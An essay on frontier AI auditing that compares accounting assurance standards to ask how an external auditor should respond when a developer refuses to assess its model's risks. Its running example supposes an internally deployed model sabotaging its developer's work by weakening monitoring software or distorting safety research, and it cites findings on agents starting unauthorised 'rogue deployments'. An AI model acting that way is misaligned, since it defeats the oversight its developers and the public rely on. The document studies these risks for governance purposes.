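# External auditing when an AI developer declines to assess its own risks

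## The question and the parties to it

Frontier AI developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, are companies that build AI models at or near the limit of what current systems can do. These models might help someone make a biological weapon, or might act against the people who run them. The companies have therefore begun to write assessments of the risk of catastrophe, and a few outside bodies have begun to check them. This arrangement resembles a financial audit, in which management prepares the accounts and an independent auditor tells outsiders how far they can rely on them. It depends on the developer preparing an assessment. If the developer declines, the auditor can either make the assessment itself or report only that it is missing.

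### What a risk assessment contains

A risk assessment is a reasoned judgement of how likely and how severe the harms from a model or its use are, together with the evidence for that judgement. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) describes the stages of the work, following general standards for risk management. An organisation first sets the scope and decides what level of risk it would accept. It then identifies the sources of risk, the events that could follow from them and the controls already in place. Next, it analyses the risk by estimating likelihood and consequences, and evaluates it by comparing the estimate with the level it would accept. If the risk is too high, the organisation adds safeguards until the risk is acceptable.

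Assessors of a frontier model usually describe the hazards as threat models, which are accounts of who or what could cause a harm and how. Capability tests show whether the model can do the harmful thing, and records of its behaviour give some indication of whether it tends to. The assessor then considers whether the safeguards, such as monitoring software or filters on dangerous requests, would stop or expose the attempt, and finally judges the remaining risk.

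Anthropic's risk report of August 2026 is a full-scale example. It runs to 186 pages and covers four threat models, according to a security commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). For each threat, the report examines capabilities, behaviours, mitigations and the overall level of risk (the blogger thezvi, *Anthropic Risk Report*, 2026). Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings (a model pursuing aims its developer did not intend) from "very low" to "low". It kept its rating for automated research and development at "low", but with less confidence, because models now score so well on its best task-based tests that the results are no longer very informative.

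These ratings are in words because the risks are hard to quantify. Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, contrasts AI with nuclear power, where regulators put numbers on a short list of ways to damage a reactor core. AI developers worry about a much wider and vaguer set of harms, many of them from systems that do not exist yet, and they have no statistics for working out how often those harms would occur. The AI agent incidents of 2026, which happened after Karnofsky wrote, supply some case material but hardly enough to estimate rates. An assessment is therefore largely an argument that depends on the assessor's judgement, and two competent assessors could rate the risk differently on the same evidence.

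A safety framework is a developer's published rules for which risks it assesses, at what thresholds it acts, and how. A developer can have a detailed framework without having done the assessment it calls for. Google DeepMind's 2024 framework, one of Karnofsky's examples, lists capabilities the company intends to test for and the stronger safeguards that the results could require. Karnofsky regards such frameworks as early versions that companies should expect to revise.

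### Who makes it, who checks it and who reads it

Management means the people who run the developer and answer for its risk decisions. They normally make the assessment or have their staff make it. They also hold most of the evidence and decide whether the company uses the model. In *Notes on axes of variation in third party risk assessment*, Buck, of the AI safety group Redwood Research, suspects that in the most dangerous period third parties should generate only a small part of the relevant facts, with the company reporting the rest.

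The drawback is that management has a stake in the answer. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* says confirmation bias and conflicted incentives can spoil a developer's own safety case, which is a structured argument that a risk is acceptably small. The reviewers examined Google DeepMind's public case that its models were unable to scheme and found new concerns serious enough to affect the case's scope and its use for decisions. Some checking can also happen inside the company, and *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) examines how to organise it. But internal auditors still work for the developer, so outsiders have reason to want an auditor who does not.

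An external auditor is an independent outside body that examines a developer and reports a conclusion others can rely on. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines the auditor's work as verifying the developer's claims about safety and security and evaluating its systems and practices against relevant standards, both with deep access to non-public information. If a missing assessment leaves management with no claim about a risk, the auditor has nothing to verify, but it can still compare what management did with what a standard required.

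The readers of the auditor's report include regulators, the developer's board, investors, insurers and the public. Few of them could examine the evidence themselves, since much of it is confidential and takes expertise to interpret. Brundage and colleagues propose giving the full report to boards and executives, and in some cases to regulators, and a summary or redacted version to everyone else. A board that learns of a missing assessment can order one, and a regulator may be able to compel one, depending on the law. Members of the public can do neither, and the auditor's own estimate of the risk may be the only one they see.

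AI audits are moving from voluntary practice into law and company pledges, but auditors are still few and work under contract with the firms they examine. California's governor signed two laws on AI evaluators in the autumn of 2026 and asked a group of experts to advise on whether evaluators should work inside the leading companies, as Jefferson Public Radio reported in *'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*. In Congress, the FRONTIER Act would embed outside evaluators in AI labs, according to Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026). On 16 November OpenAI named four assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* and linked the programme to its commitments under the White House accord, a voluntary agreement between the US government and AI companies. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California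 legislator who backed both state laws, told Jefferson Public Radio that evaluators admit to being careful "because we want them to let us back in". Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objected that OpenAI can often approve the members of the assessors' teams and choose which employees they speak to. OpenAI replied, in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), that assessors can ask to speak to others and that no standards for such work exist yet.

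### A developer with no assessment

Suppose a developer has trained a new model and uses it internally without releasing it. The model writes much of the company's code, runs experiments for its researchers and helps maintain the software that monitors other AI agents. The model might sabotage this work, for example by weakening the monitoring software or distorting the results of safety research, in ways that staff would not notice until much later. The developer's safety framework, or a law that applies to it, calls for an assessment of that risk.

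The developer brings in an external auditor and lets it test the model, read the logs of what the model has done, inspect the monitoring records and interview staff. The developer has not assessed sabotage risk and does not intend to, and management says so when the auditor asks for the assessment.

The auditor in this case has access, so it could do at least some of the missing work. An auditor whom the developer had shut out could not assess the risk properly and would only have to decide how to report that. The model's internal use also matters, because no public launch will prompt outsiders to test it. Brundage and colleagues want audits to cover internal deployment because a model can cause harm without ever reaching a customer.

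In October 2025 Anthropic published a pilot report on sabotage risk that shows what the missing document might look like, along with an internal review and an outside one by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic argued that the risk from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low but not negligible, and that the same went for future models within stated limits. In *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR commented on the adequacy of the information and the rigour of the analysis in a similar Anthropic report on a later model. The auditor in the example cannot do this kind of review because management has offered no reasoning to criticise.

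On the first answer, the auditor makes the missing assessment. It runs the tests, studies the logs and safeguards, and publishes its own judgement of how likely sabotage is and how bad it could be. One argument for this is that readers want to know whether the model is dangerous, and learning only that nobody has looked doesn't help them much. The auditor also already has access to the evidence, and it has less reason than management to hope for a reassuring result. If it only reports the refusal, the model stays in use without anyone having judged the risk.

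For *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR obtained access to the most capable internal models of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and to non-public information about how the companies used and monitored them. It then assessed for itself whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. METR judged that they plausibly could start small ones but could not make them hard to shut down. The companies had volunteered, and METR was not acting in place of a management that had refused to assess its own risks. The report is therefore good evidence that an outsider can make such an assessment, but it does not settle whether an auditor should make one because the developer will not.

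The second answer is that the auditor should report the refusal and not do the assessment itself. The auditor states that the developer should have assessed the risk of sabotage and did not. It then gives a qualified conclusion, which is favourable except for that matter, or an adverse one if the omission undermines the whole. The argument for this answer is that management chose to use the model and should have to explain why it thinks the use is safe. An auditor that writes the assessment relieves management of that duty and may have to judge its own work at the next audit. On this view, the missing assessment is the auditor's most important finding, and a competent substitute from the auditor could make the omission look like a formality.

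Current practice also includes a small-scale version of this, in which the refusal concerns single statements rather than a whole assessment. Apollo Research, one of OpenAI's four assessors, may not publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm a statement, Apollo can say so publicly and explain how this limits its conclusions, according to the terms quoted by thezvi in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

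The two answers differ on whether the auditor should do management's work at all. They are not strict opposites, because an auditor that makes the assessment can also record that management failed to make one.

### Independence and objectivity

Independence means freedom from interests, ties and roles that could bias the auditor or appear to. Objectivity means judging the evidence without bias, whatever one's ties. *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter from the AI Evaluator Forum with more than 100 signatories, lists the two as separate requirements. Its conditions for independence include that AI companies should not own or govern the evaluator, have other significant business with it, or make its payment depend on what it finds. Anyone can check such conditions from a contract or a list of shareholders. Objectivity is harder to check because it concerns how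 someone reasons.

An auditor can be fairly objective without being fully independent. METR takes no payment for its assessments, but developers including Anthropic have given it access and tokens (the units in which companies meter use of their models), as METR's *Featured Research* discloses. METR also acknowledged in its Frontier Risk Report that its need for good relations with companies had affected some of its judgement calls, such as which redactions to contest. Yet its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (May 2026) concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported its claim that the risk was very low. One unwelcome finding does not prove that a reviewer is free of bias, but a reviewer anxious to please would have softened it.

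Buck's notes describe the opposite case. AI Lab Watch, a scorecard of AI companies, worked from public evidence and so had no privileged access to lose. It at first gave Google a poor rating for security because Google had disclosed little about it, and some people at Google DeepMind said this made the scorecard less credible to them. Buck sees a trade-off in marking companies down for silence. Companies have less to gain by hiding bad news, but readers can no longer take the score as the assessor's best estimate. Whether to call this bias is debatable, since it may have been a deliberate rule. Still, a scorecard with no apparent ties to Google gave its security a poor rating when the scarce evidence did not show that it was poor.

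The definition of independence covers roles as well as money. An auditor that writes the assessment in the sabotage example takes on management's role, so it is not independent even if it has no financial tie to the developer and reasons fairly.

No published text on frontier AI seems to argue directly for one of the two answers over the other. Buck's notes come closest. Buck sorts existing projects into "reviewer" and "producer" and asks whether an assessor without enough access should give a bad score or its best guess, but in the sabotage example the auditor has enough access and lacks only the assessment. *Third-Party Compliance Reviews for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* proposes that outsiders check whether a company follows its framework. Such a reviewer could record a missing assessment as a breach, but that leaves open whether anyone outside the company should then supply it. The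 Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, distinguishes confirmatory assessments, which examine how a developer did its own assessment, from robustness assessments, in which outsiders use their own methods to test claims about a model's safety. If a developer has assessed nothing, there is no work for a confirmatory assessment to examine, and there may be no claim for a robustness assessment to test.

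## Checking an assessment and making one

Accountants have long distinguished between checking someone else's evaluation and making their own. The main international standard for such work outside financial accounts is ISAE 3000 (Revised), issued by the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB). National bodies adopt it for their members, and the Malaysian Institute of Accountants' *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2022) gives the full text. The standard covers many subjects, such as a company's sustainability report or its compliance with a law. Non-accountants may also use it if they meet equally demanding rules on ethics and quality control.

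### Attestation and direct engagements

The standard distinguishes three things that people often conflate when they speak of "the assessment". The underlying subject matter is what is being examined, such as the risk that the developer's model sabotages its work. The criteria are the benchmarks for judging it. The subject matter information is the result of applying the criteria, in this case a written judgement of how high the risk is and whether it is acceptable under the framework. The two kinds of engagement differ in who judges the subject matter against the criteria.

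In an attestation engagement, a party other than the auditor measures or evaluates the subject matter against the criteria. The auditor then gathers evidence and concludes whether the resulting information is free from material misstatement, meaning errors or omissions large enough to matter to readers. In a direct engagement, the auditor does the measuring or evaluating and presents the result in its report or alongside it.

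Older names for the two were "assertion-based" and "direct reporting". The IAASB's *ISAE 3000 Basis for Conclusions* explains that the distinction depends on who makes the measurement or evaluation, not who publishes the result. An engagement can be attestation even if the information appears only in the auditor's report, as long as someone other than the auditor produced it.

Direct work is therefore a recognised form of assurance, but the requirements in ISAE 3000 are written for attestation, so an auditor doing direct work has to adapt and supplement them. Either kind of work can give reasonable or limited assurance. For reasonable assurance, the auditor does enough work to state an opinion outright, while for limited assurance it does less and reports only whether anything came to its attention that suggests a material misstatement. Limited assurance would be of little use for sabotage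 that staff might not notice for months, because a light search would probably find nothing even if sabotage had occurred.

### The role that changes hands

ISAE 3000 has five roles, and one party can hold several. In the sabotage example, the developer hired the auditor, so the parties held the following roles.

| Role | If management assesses the risk | If the auditor assesses the risk |
|---|---|---|
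| Responsible party, which answers for the underlying subject matter | Developer | Developer |
| Measurer or evaluator, which applies the criteria | Developer | Auditor |
| Engaging party, which agrees the terms of the work | Developer | Developer |
| Practitioner, which gathers evidence and gives the conclusion | Auditor | Auditor |
| Intended users, who rely on the report | Board, regulators, public | Board, regulators, public |

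When the auditor makes the assessment instead of checking the developer's, only the evaluator's role passes to the auditor. The developer still answers for the model and its use, and the auditor may never become the responsible party, the engaging party or an intended user. ISAE 3000 separates evaluating a risk from being responsible for it, which complicates the argument that an auditor who writes the assessment takes on management's role. The argument holds only if evaluating this particular risk is management's job, as it would be if a safety framework or a law required the developer to make the assessment.

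The evaluator can also be someone other than these two parties. In *We Already Have a Framework for AI Assurance*, Shea Brown (2026), whose firm BABL AI sells audits of AI systems, gives an example in which the developer is the responsible party, a specialised technical firm is the evaluator, and a regulator or business customer both commissions the audit and reads it. The auditor's work would then be attestation even though management had assessed nothing.

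Whoever evaluates a risk must have a reasonable basis for the result, even if an auditor will check it. Management cannot submit a one-page claim that sabotage is unlikely and leave the auditor to find out whether it is true. If the auditor does the evaluation instead, the auditor must have that basis. Readers then get only the auditor's judgement of the risk, whereas attestation would have given them management's judgement and the auditor's check on it.

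Under the standard, a direct engagement stays direct even if the responsible party attaches a statement accepting responsibility for the evaluation. A developer that refused to assess sabotage risk and later endorsed the auditor's findings therefore could not truthfully present them as its own audited assessment.

The criteria may be a greater obstacle than the roles. ISAE 3000 requires them to be relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable. Criteria are reliable if different auditors applying them in similar circumstances would reach reasonably consistent results. The standard's example of a choice of criteria is customer satisfaction, which one evaluator might measure by complaints resolved and another by repeat purchases. Sabotage risk is harder to judge consistently, because a framework may say only that the risk must be "low" without defining the word. It is much easier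 for auditors to agree on whether the developer made an assessment at all. An auditor with suitable criteria for only part of a subject may report on that part, and may need to make clear that the report covers only that part. The auditor could also publish its best judgement of the whole risk, but without claiming to have followed the standard.

### When management will not evaluate

In the example, the auditor learns after starting work that management will not produce an assessment. If the auditor accepted the job as attestation, the engagement now has no evaluator, so it arguably lacks one of its preconditions, a suitable division of roles. ISAE 3000 requires the auditor to discuss such a problem with the parties, then decide whether they can resolve it, whether to continue and how to report it.

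Turning the job into a direct engagement would change its terms, and the auditor may agree to that only with reasonable justification. One accepted reason is a change in circumstances that affects what the intended users require. Management's refusal might qualify, since users who expected its assessment now have none. The auditor must not disregard evidence obtained before the change. Under the standard, a refusal to provide a requested statement can be evidence, so an auditor who goes on to make the assessment must still take management's refusal into account.

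US accountants have a separate rule for direct work. In September 2020 the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) issued Statement on Standards for Attestation Engagements No. 21 (SSAE 21), which created two types of examination, an engagement that gives reasonable assurance. In an assertion-based examination, covered by section 205 of the attestation standards (AT-C 205), the responsible party evaluates the subject and gives the auditor a written assertion about it. In a direct examination, covered by section 206, the auditor evaluates the subject, and the responsible party does not have to evaluate it or provide an assertion. The responsible party must still acknowledge responsibility for the underlying subject matter, according to the Journal of Accountancy's *‘Direct examination’ engagement created by SSAE No. 21* (2020). The change took effect for reports dated 15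 June 2022 or later.

The rule's wording seems to cover a developer that simply refuses to assess its own risks. The MNCPA, an accountants' society in Minnesota, describes the result as examinations "with or without the assertion of a responsible party", which doesn't specify why the assertion is missing. However, Section 206 does not apply where other sections require an assertion-based examination, as O'Reilly's *AT-C 206 Direct Examination Engagements* notes, so the AICPA did not make management's evaluation optional for every subject.

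The rule's purpose fits less well when a developer refuses to assess its own risks. According to the Journal of Accountancy, the rule lets auditors report on new and complex subjects for organisations that may lack the expertise to evaluate them. A frontier developer usually has that expertise. Its staff trained the model, hold the logs and know the monitoring software better than a visiting auditor could, and Anthropic's reports show that a developer can write an assessment of sabotage risk. A developer might reply that nobody yet has reliable methods for judging this risk. That would make it more like the organisations the rule was written for, but the auditor would lack reliable methods too.

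A developer could also fulfil the duty to acknowledge responsibility for its model in one sentence, and still decline to say how dangerous it thinks the model is. The acknowledgement establishes who is responsible for the model, but is no reason to think its use is safe. Even after a valid direct examination, the developer would still have to meet any separate duty to make an assessment under its framework or the law.

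Somebody also has to choose the criteria. In March 2026 the AICPA's standards board proposed changes to several sections, including 206. The accounting firm RSM replied on the AICPA's *Response Template for Exposure Draft of Proposed SSAE* (2026). Under the wording RSM discussed, the responsible party or the party hiring the auditor selects the criteria. In the sabotage example, the developer is both. If it refused to choose, the auditor would have to fall back on the developer's published framework, provided it was precise enough.

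An auditor working under section 205 faces the refusal more directly, because that section depends on a written assertion. A 2020 practitioners' guide, in its chapter *AT-C 105 Concepts Common to All Attestation Engagements*, tells the auditor to request one and divides refusals according to who hired the auditor. Two revision cards for accountancy candidates give the outcomes, though such cards simplify and are weaker evidence than the standard's own text. CPA Exam Coach's *Attestation Engagement Reports A20-236x* says that if the responsible party is also the client, the auditor should withdraw from the examination where law or regulation permits. If somebody else is the client, according to *Attestation Engagement Reports A20-237x* from the same publisher, the auditor should disclose the refusal and restrict the report to that client.

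In the sabotage example, the developer hired the auditor, so under this rule the auditor would withdraw without assessing the risk or issuing an adverse report. If a regulator had hired the auditor, the regulator would read about the refusal but the public would not. An older US rule, *AT Section 101* of the PCAOB, which oversees the auditors of US public companies, let an auditor report on the subject matter even without a written assertion. The auditor was supposed to restrict who could use that report.

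These rules suit a market in which the client wants a favourable report and loses it by refusing to cooperate. A developer that uses its model only internally may not need such a report, and its refusal affects people outside the contract. The US rules on refusal are therefore a poor guide to what the public should receive, though they show that accountants take a missing assertion seriously.

### Auditors who report directly by law

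Government auditors often don't wait for the audited body to make a claim. In a performance audit, the auditor examines how well a public programme works or uses its money. The Accountant, reporting on the draft of the revised ISAE 3000, lists performance audits as an example of direct engagements. But the final standard includes value for money among its examples of attestation, for cases where another party has done the measuring, so the subject of an audit doesn't determine which type of engagement it is.

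Public auditors have legal backing that hired auditors lack. ISAE 3000 notes that legislation generally sets out the roles of public audit bodies and the government entities they audit, and often gives the auditors a right of access to information. Legislation may also require the auditors to report directly to a minister, the legislature or the public if the audited body tries to limit their work. Some engagements go ahead even though the party that would normally evaluate the subject objects, for example because a legislature or court has ordered them.

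This precedent gives some support to direct assessment of AI risk, because it shows that an auditor can evaluate a subject directly and still be recognised as an auditor. But a performance auditor has a mandate to assess directly, usually with the legislature as a reader, and is not standing in for officials who refused to do their part. The auditor in the sabotage example works under a contract with the developer and has no such mandate. An AI auditor with a statutory mandate and right of access would resemble a government auditor more closely, and lawmakers would then decide whether it assessed risk directly.

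### What AI evaluators call these things

People who work on AI safety have developed their own terms, which only partly match the accountants' terms. Buck sorts existing projects into reviewers and producers in his notes, and he also separates generating facts from analysing evidence. His examples of generating facts include tests of dangerous capabilities and attempts to break into a company's computers. METR's review of Anthropic's sabotage report is an example of analysing evidence.

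All six entries in his table that only generate facts are producers. Of the five that only analyse evidence, three are reviewers and two are producers. The producers in this second group include AI Lab Watch and SaferAI's ratings of companies' risk management, which are original assessments based on existing evidence.

A reviewer does roughly what an auditor does in an attestation engagement. Many producers report only facts, which is not enough for a direct engagement. A finding that a model disabled its monitoring in some number of test runs becomes a risk assessment only after someone weighs it with the other evidence and judges the result against criteria. The work of a producer who reports only facts is closest to an agreed-upon procedures engagement, in which an accountant carries out specified checks and reports the findings without a conclusion.

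In the sabotage example, the main gap is in analysis rather than facts, since the auditor can already read the logs and monitoring records. Buck thinks generating facts and analysing evidence may need very different skills, and he doubts that the people who test a company's security need to work for the organisation making the overall assessment. If he is right, an auditor could supply the missing analysis using facts from the developer or specialist testers, without building a large testing operation. It would still have to check that those facts were sound.

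In addition to the confirmatory and robustness assessments described earlier, the Frontier Model Forum describes "supplementation", in which outsiders help a developer assess a model when it needs more expertise or staff. This has the same rationale as SSAE 21, but in ISAE 3000's terms the outsider is helping the evaluator and is not the auditor. It also depends on a developer that wants help. The Forum holds that outside assessments complement internal safety work and do not replace it, which counts against using them to fill a gap left by a refusal. However, the Forum's members are AI developers, and its report describes their practices without setting standards. The report also leaves out assessments of regulatory compliance, in which a missing assessment would be identified as a breach.

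Brundage and colleagues define frontier AI auditing more broadly, to cover practices as well as claims. The auditor judges practices against standards that include the company's own stated policies, regulations and industry best practice. Verifying a claim is attestation, while evaluating practices is direct work if the developer has not evaluated them itself. The definition also covers the systems themselves, so the auditor could examine the model, but it does not require the auditor to produce the risk estimate that management was responsible for producing.

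Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to be able to define the metrics and criteria, rather than be confined to the developer's approach. This would help where a developer's framework is vague or lenient. It also leaves more to the auditor's discretion, since the same body would set the criteria and judge the risk against them. ISAE 3000 points to a partial remedy, which is to involve the intended users in choosing the criteria.

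| Term | Nearest equivalent in accounting | Use when management has assessed nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer (Buck) | Auditor in an attestation engagement | Has no assessment to review |
| Producer that analyses evidence (Buck) | Auditor in a direct engagement | Can assess the risk, given access |
| Producer that generates facts (Buck) | Agreed-upon procedures | Can supply evidence, but no overall judgement |
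| Confirmation (Frontier Model Forum) | Attestation | Has no assessment to confirm |
| Robustness (Frontier Model Forum) | Attestation using the auditor's own tests | Needs a safety claim to test |
| Supplementation (Frontier Model Forum) | Help for the evaluator | Needs a developer that wants an assessment |
| Evaluating practices (Brundage and colleagues) | Direct engagement on compliance | Can record the omission |

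Brown argues that the AI field should stop inventing such structures and use ISAE 3000, which already covers independence, evidence and the form of conclusions. The firm's business gives Brown an interest in the argument, but the approach has a precedent. The EU's Digital Services Act requires independent audits of very large online platforms, and the European Commission modelled the audit method on ISAE 3000 and required reasonable assurance. By Brown's account, auditors handled procedural questions well, such as whether a platform had a process for managing risk, but struggled to judge how the algorithms behaved because there were hardly any agreed criteria for it.

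The same division applies to the sabotage example. Brown says an engagement may examine whether, and how far, an organisation has carried out a risk assessment. Auditors could report on that with their existing methods. To judge the risk itself, they would need criteria and answers to questions Brown considers unsettled, such as how many outputs make a sufficient sample when a model's behaviour varies from run to run. This gives auditors a practical reason to start with the missing assessment, though it is more important to know about the risk.

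### The sabotage example worked both ways

An attestation engagement requires a statement for the auditor to check. If management has said nothing about the level of sabotage risk but has published a statement that it complies with its safety framework, the auditor can check that statement. The report could open: "In our opinion, the developer's statement that it complied with its safety framework is not fairly stated, because the framework requires an assessment of sabotage risk and the developer made none." Whether this should be a qualified or an adverse conclusion depends on how much of the framework the omission affects.

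A reader may conclude from this sentence that the developer failed in a duty it had set itself, and that its claim to have complied is unreliable. But the reader learns nothing about how likely the model is to sabotage anything, because the sentence would be equally true if the developer had excellent monitoring and never wrote up its reasoning, or if the model were already tampering with the logs.

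If the developer had published no such statement, the auditor could compare its conduct with the framework and report the same omission. Under ISAE 3000 that would be a direct engagement, because the auditor, not the developer, would be evaluating compliance. Reporting a refusal can therefore be direct work too. The two answers differ in subject matter, which is the developer's compliance in one and the level of risk in the other.

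If the auditor assesses the risk, its report could open: "We assessed the risk that the model sabotages the developer's work. We judge that serious sabotage is unlikely at present, but that the developer's monitoring would probably miss a gradual attempt." A reader could conclude that an outsider with access to the evidence considers the danger limited for now but has found a weakness the developer should fix, and a board could act on this the same day.

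The reader cannot conclude that management agrees with the judgement, or that anyone outside the auditor's organisation has checked it. The reader also could not tell from the opening sentence that management had refused to make an assessment. ISAE 3000 requires the report to identify the responsible party and, if different, the evaluator, so a careful reader would learn that the auditor had made the assessment, but would learn of the refusal only if the auditor reported that as well. If the same auditor returned next year to examine how the developer manages this risk, it might have to judge its own earlier work, which is called the self-review threat.

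## How an auditor reports a missing assessment

An auditor that reports a developer's refusal instead of doing the missing assessment itself still has to decide what to conclude. Financial auditors make a similar decision when a company's accounts leave something out, and their standards distinguish a proven failure from a lack of evidence. A missing risk assessment can be either, depending on what the auditor agreed to report on and what the developer failed to provide.

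### Five situations

In the sabotage example, management has assessed nothing, admits it and gives the auditor access. Other cases will be less clear.

A developer may publish an assessment that omits a risk or a use of the model. It might cover help with biological weapons but not sabotage, or the version that customers use but not the company's internal use. Readers may not notice the gap if the rest of the assessment is careful. The auditor finds it by comparing the assessment with what the safety framework or the law requires.

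Another developer may assess sabotage and conclude from inadequate evidence that the risk is low. As described earlier, METR criticized Anthropic's claim about automated research on similar grounds. In such cases, management has given its reasoning, so the auditor can say where it fails.

Management may also say that it has an assessment but refuse to publish it, perhaps because it describes security weaknesses. If the auditor can't see the assessment either, the auditor has only management's word that it exists. If management shows it to the auditor, the auditor can examine it as usual, and withholding it from the public is a failure only if the developer had a duty to publish it.

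Finally, management may have made no assessment and also denied the auditor access to the model, the logs and the staff. The auditor then has no reasoning from management to review and cannot assess the risks itself.

If a developer writes only a page of reassurance, the auditor should report the assessment as missing rather than weak, because unsupported claims of safety aren't a risk assessment. Otherwise, a developer could get a milder finding without assessing any risks.

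### Proven failure and missing evidence

International Standard on Auditing (ISA) 705 covers audits of financial statements in which the auditor cannot give a clean opinion. *International Standard on Auditing 705 (Revised)*, published by South Africa's audit regulator, IRBA, gives the international text. National versions can differ, and Ireland's regulator, IAASA, revised its own in May 2026 (*International Standard on Auditing (Ireland) 705*, 2026). ISA 705 doesn't apply to reports on AI risk, but ISAE 3000, which could, uses the same three findings.

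An auditor may depart from a clean opinion either because the evidence shows that the accounts contain a material misstatement, or because the auditor could not get enough evidence to know whether they do. In both cases, the auditor then judges whether the effects, or possible effects, are pervasive.

| Reason | Material but not pervasive | Material and pervasive |
|---|---|---|
| The accounts contain a misstatement | Qualified opinion | Adverse opinion |
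| The auditor could not get enough evidence | Qualified opinion | Disclaimer |

An auditor gives an adverse opinion when it has found the accounts wrong as a whole, and a disclaimer when it doesn't know whether they are right. A qualified opinion can result from either a misstatement or missing evidence, and its wording shows which. The auditor writes "except for the effects of" the matter if there is a misstatement, and "except for the possible effects of" it if evidence is missing. ISA 705 doesn't allow the auditor to write "subject to" instead, which the standard-setters considered neither clear nor forceful enough.

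Effects are pervasive if they are not confined to specific parts of the accounts, or if they are confined to parts that make up a substantial proportion of the whole. Effects on disclosures, the explanations that accompany the figures, are also pervasive if they are fundamental to readers' understanding. The auditor decides this by judgement, without a numerical threshold. Omitting information that the accounting rules require can also be a misstatement.

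Two model reports in the standard show how much of the missing work an auditor does. In one, a company has valued its inventory at cost when the rules required a lower figure. The company's records show what the reduction should have been, so the auditor states the amount and qualifies the opinion. In the other, a group has left a newly acquired subsidiary out of its accounts because it has not yet valued some of the subsidiary's assets and liabilities. The auditor gives an adverse opinion and says that the effects of the omission "have not been determined". Auditors can therefore give an adverse opinion, their most severe finding, without doing the calculation that management left undone.

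A similar rule covers missing disclosures. The auditor describes what management omitted, and also supplies the information if doing so is legal and practicable and the auditor has enough evidence for it. Under the guidance, supplying it is not practicable if management never prepared the disclosure or the auditor cannot readily obtain it. By analogy, an auditor that has read a withheld risk assessment might have to report what it contains, unless the law protects that information, but would not have to write an assessment if it found none.

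An auditor that issues an adverse opinion or a disclaimer must still describe any other matter it knows of that would have led it to modify the opinion. If the logs in the sabotage example showed that the model had switched off a monitor, an auditor following this rule would have to report that even though it had already reported the missing assessment.

The standard also sets out steps to take before the report if management restricts the audit after the auditor has accepted the work. The auditor first asks management to lift the restriction. If management refuses, the auditor tells the board and considers whether other procedures could supply the evidence. If they could, the restriction doesn't count as a limit on the audit. If they could not, and the possible effects are material but not pervasive, the auditor qualifies the opinion. If the effects could be pervasive, the auditor withdraws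 if that is legal and practicable, and otherwise disclaims an opinion.

Withdrawal would serve the public badly in the sabotage example, as would the US rules on a missing assertion, because outsiders might never learn why the auditor had left. An auditor that has nearly finished may instead complete what work it can, disclaim an opinion and explain the restriction before withdrawing. This looks like the better default for AI audits.

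### How the subject matter changes the finding

Whether a refusal is a proven failure or missing evidence depends on what the auditor's conclusion is about, so the table in ISA 705 does not settle it. If the audit concerns the developer's duty to assess, as stated in its framework or in law, management's admission that it made no assessment is strong evidence that the developer breached that duty, provided the auditor finds nothing to contradict the admission. The auditor can report this without any information about the model's behaviour.

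If the audit concerns the level of risk, the criterion might be that sabotage risk must be low. The developer's refusal to assess that risk removes one source of evidence but doesn't show that the risk is high. The auditor has to decide whether the remaining evidence is enough to reach a conclusion. An adverse conclusion would require evidence that the risk is higher than the criterion allows. An auditor who reached one merely because nobody had assessed the risk would be marking the developer down for silence, as AI Lab Watch did with Google.

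The following table applies this reasoning to all five situations, extending ISA 705 by analogy because no accounting standard covers them. In any row, the conclusion in the right-hand column can be adverse if the auditor has independent evidence that the risk is too high.

| Situation | Audit of the duty to assess | Audit of the level of risk |
|---|---|---|
| No assessment, but access | Proven failure: qualified or adverse | Conclusion from other evidence if there is enough; otherwise qualified or disclaimer |
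| Assessment omits a risk or internal use | Proven failure for the omitted part: qualified, or adverse if that part is central | Qualified for the omitted part if other evidence can't fill the gap; disclaimer if it could change the overall level |
| Assessment too weak for its conclusion | Proven failure only if the duty includes a standard of quality | Conclusion from other evidence if there is enough; otherwise qualified or disclaimer |
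| Assessment withheld from the auditor | Disclaimer if the auditor cannot confirm that it exists; qualified or adverse if the duty includes showing it | Conclusion from other evidence if there is enough; otherwise qualified or disclaimer |
| No assessment and no access | Qualified or adverse if management admits the omission; otherwise disclaimer | Disclaimer or withdrawal |

The findings differ most in the bottom row. If a developer denies access, the auditor may know almost nothing about the model but can still report a clear breach, provided management has admitted in writing that no assessment exists. A developer therefore can't avoid a finding on its duty by denying access, unless it also doesn't disclose whether an assessment exists.

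Weak assessments are harder to handle when the auditor is checking whether the developer met its duty to assess risk. If a framework requires the developer only to "assess" sabotage risk, a poor assessment may meet the requirement as written. The auditor could argue that the duty implies a competent assessment, but it would then be applying a criterion the developer never accepted. The auditor would not need to make this argument if the framework specified the threat models, evidence and reasoning required.

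The choice of subject matter also affects how bad the result looks for the developer. A refusal to assess risk can lead to an adverse conclusion in an audit of the duty to assess, but to a disclaimer in an audit of the risk itself, and a disclaimer can read as if the auditor didn't finish its work. A developer that negotiates its own audit terms and expects to have no assessment to show therefore has a reason to prefer an audit of the risk. A regulator, or an auditor with enough bargaining power, could prevent this by insisting that the terms also cover the duty.

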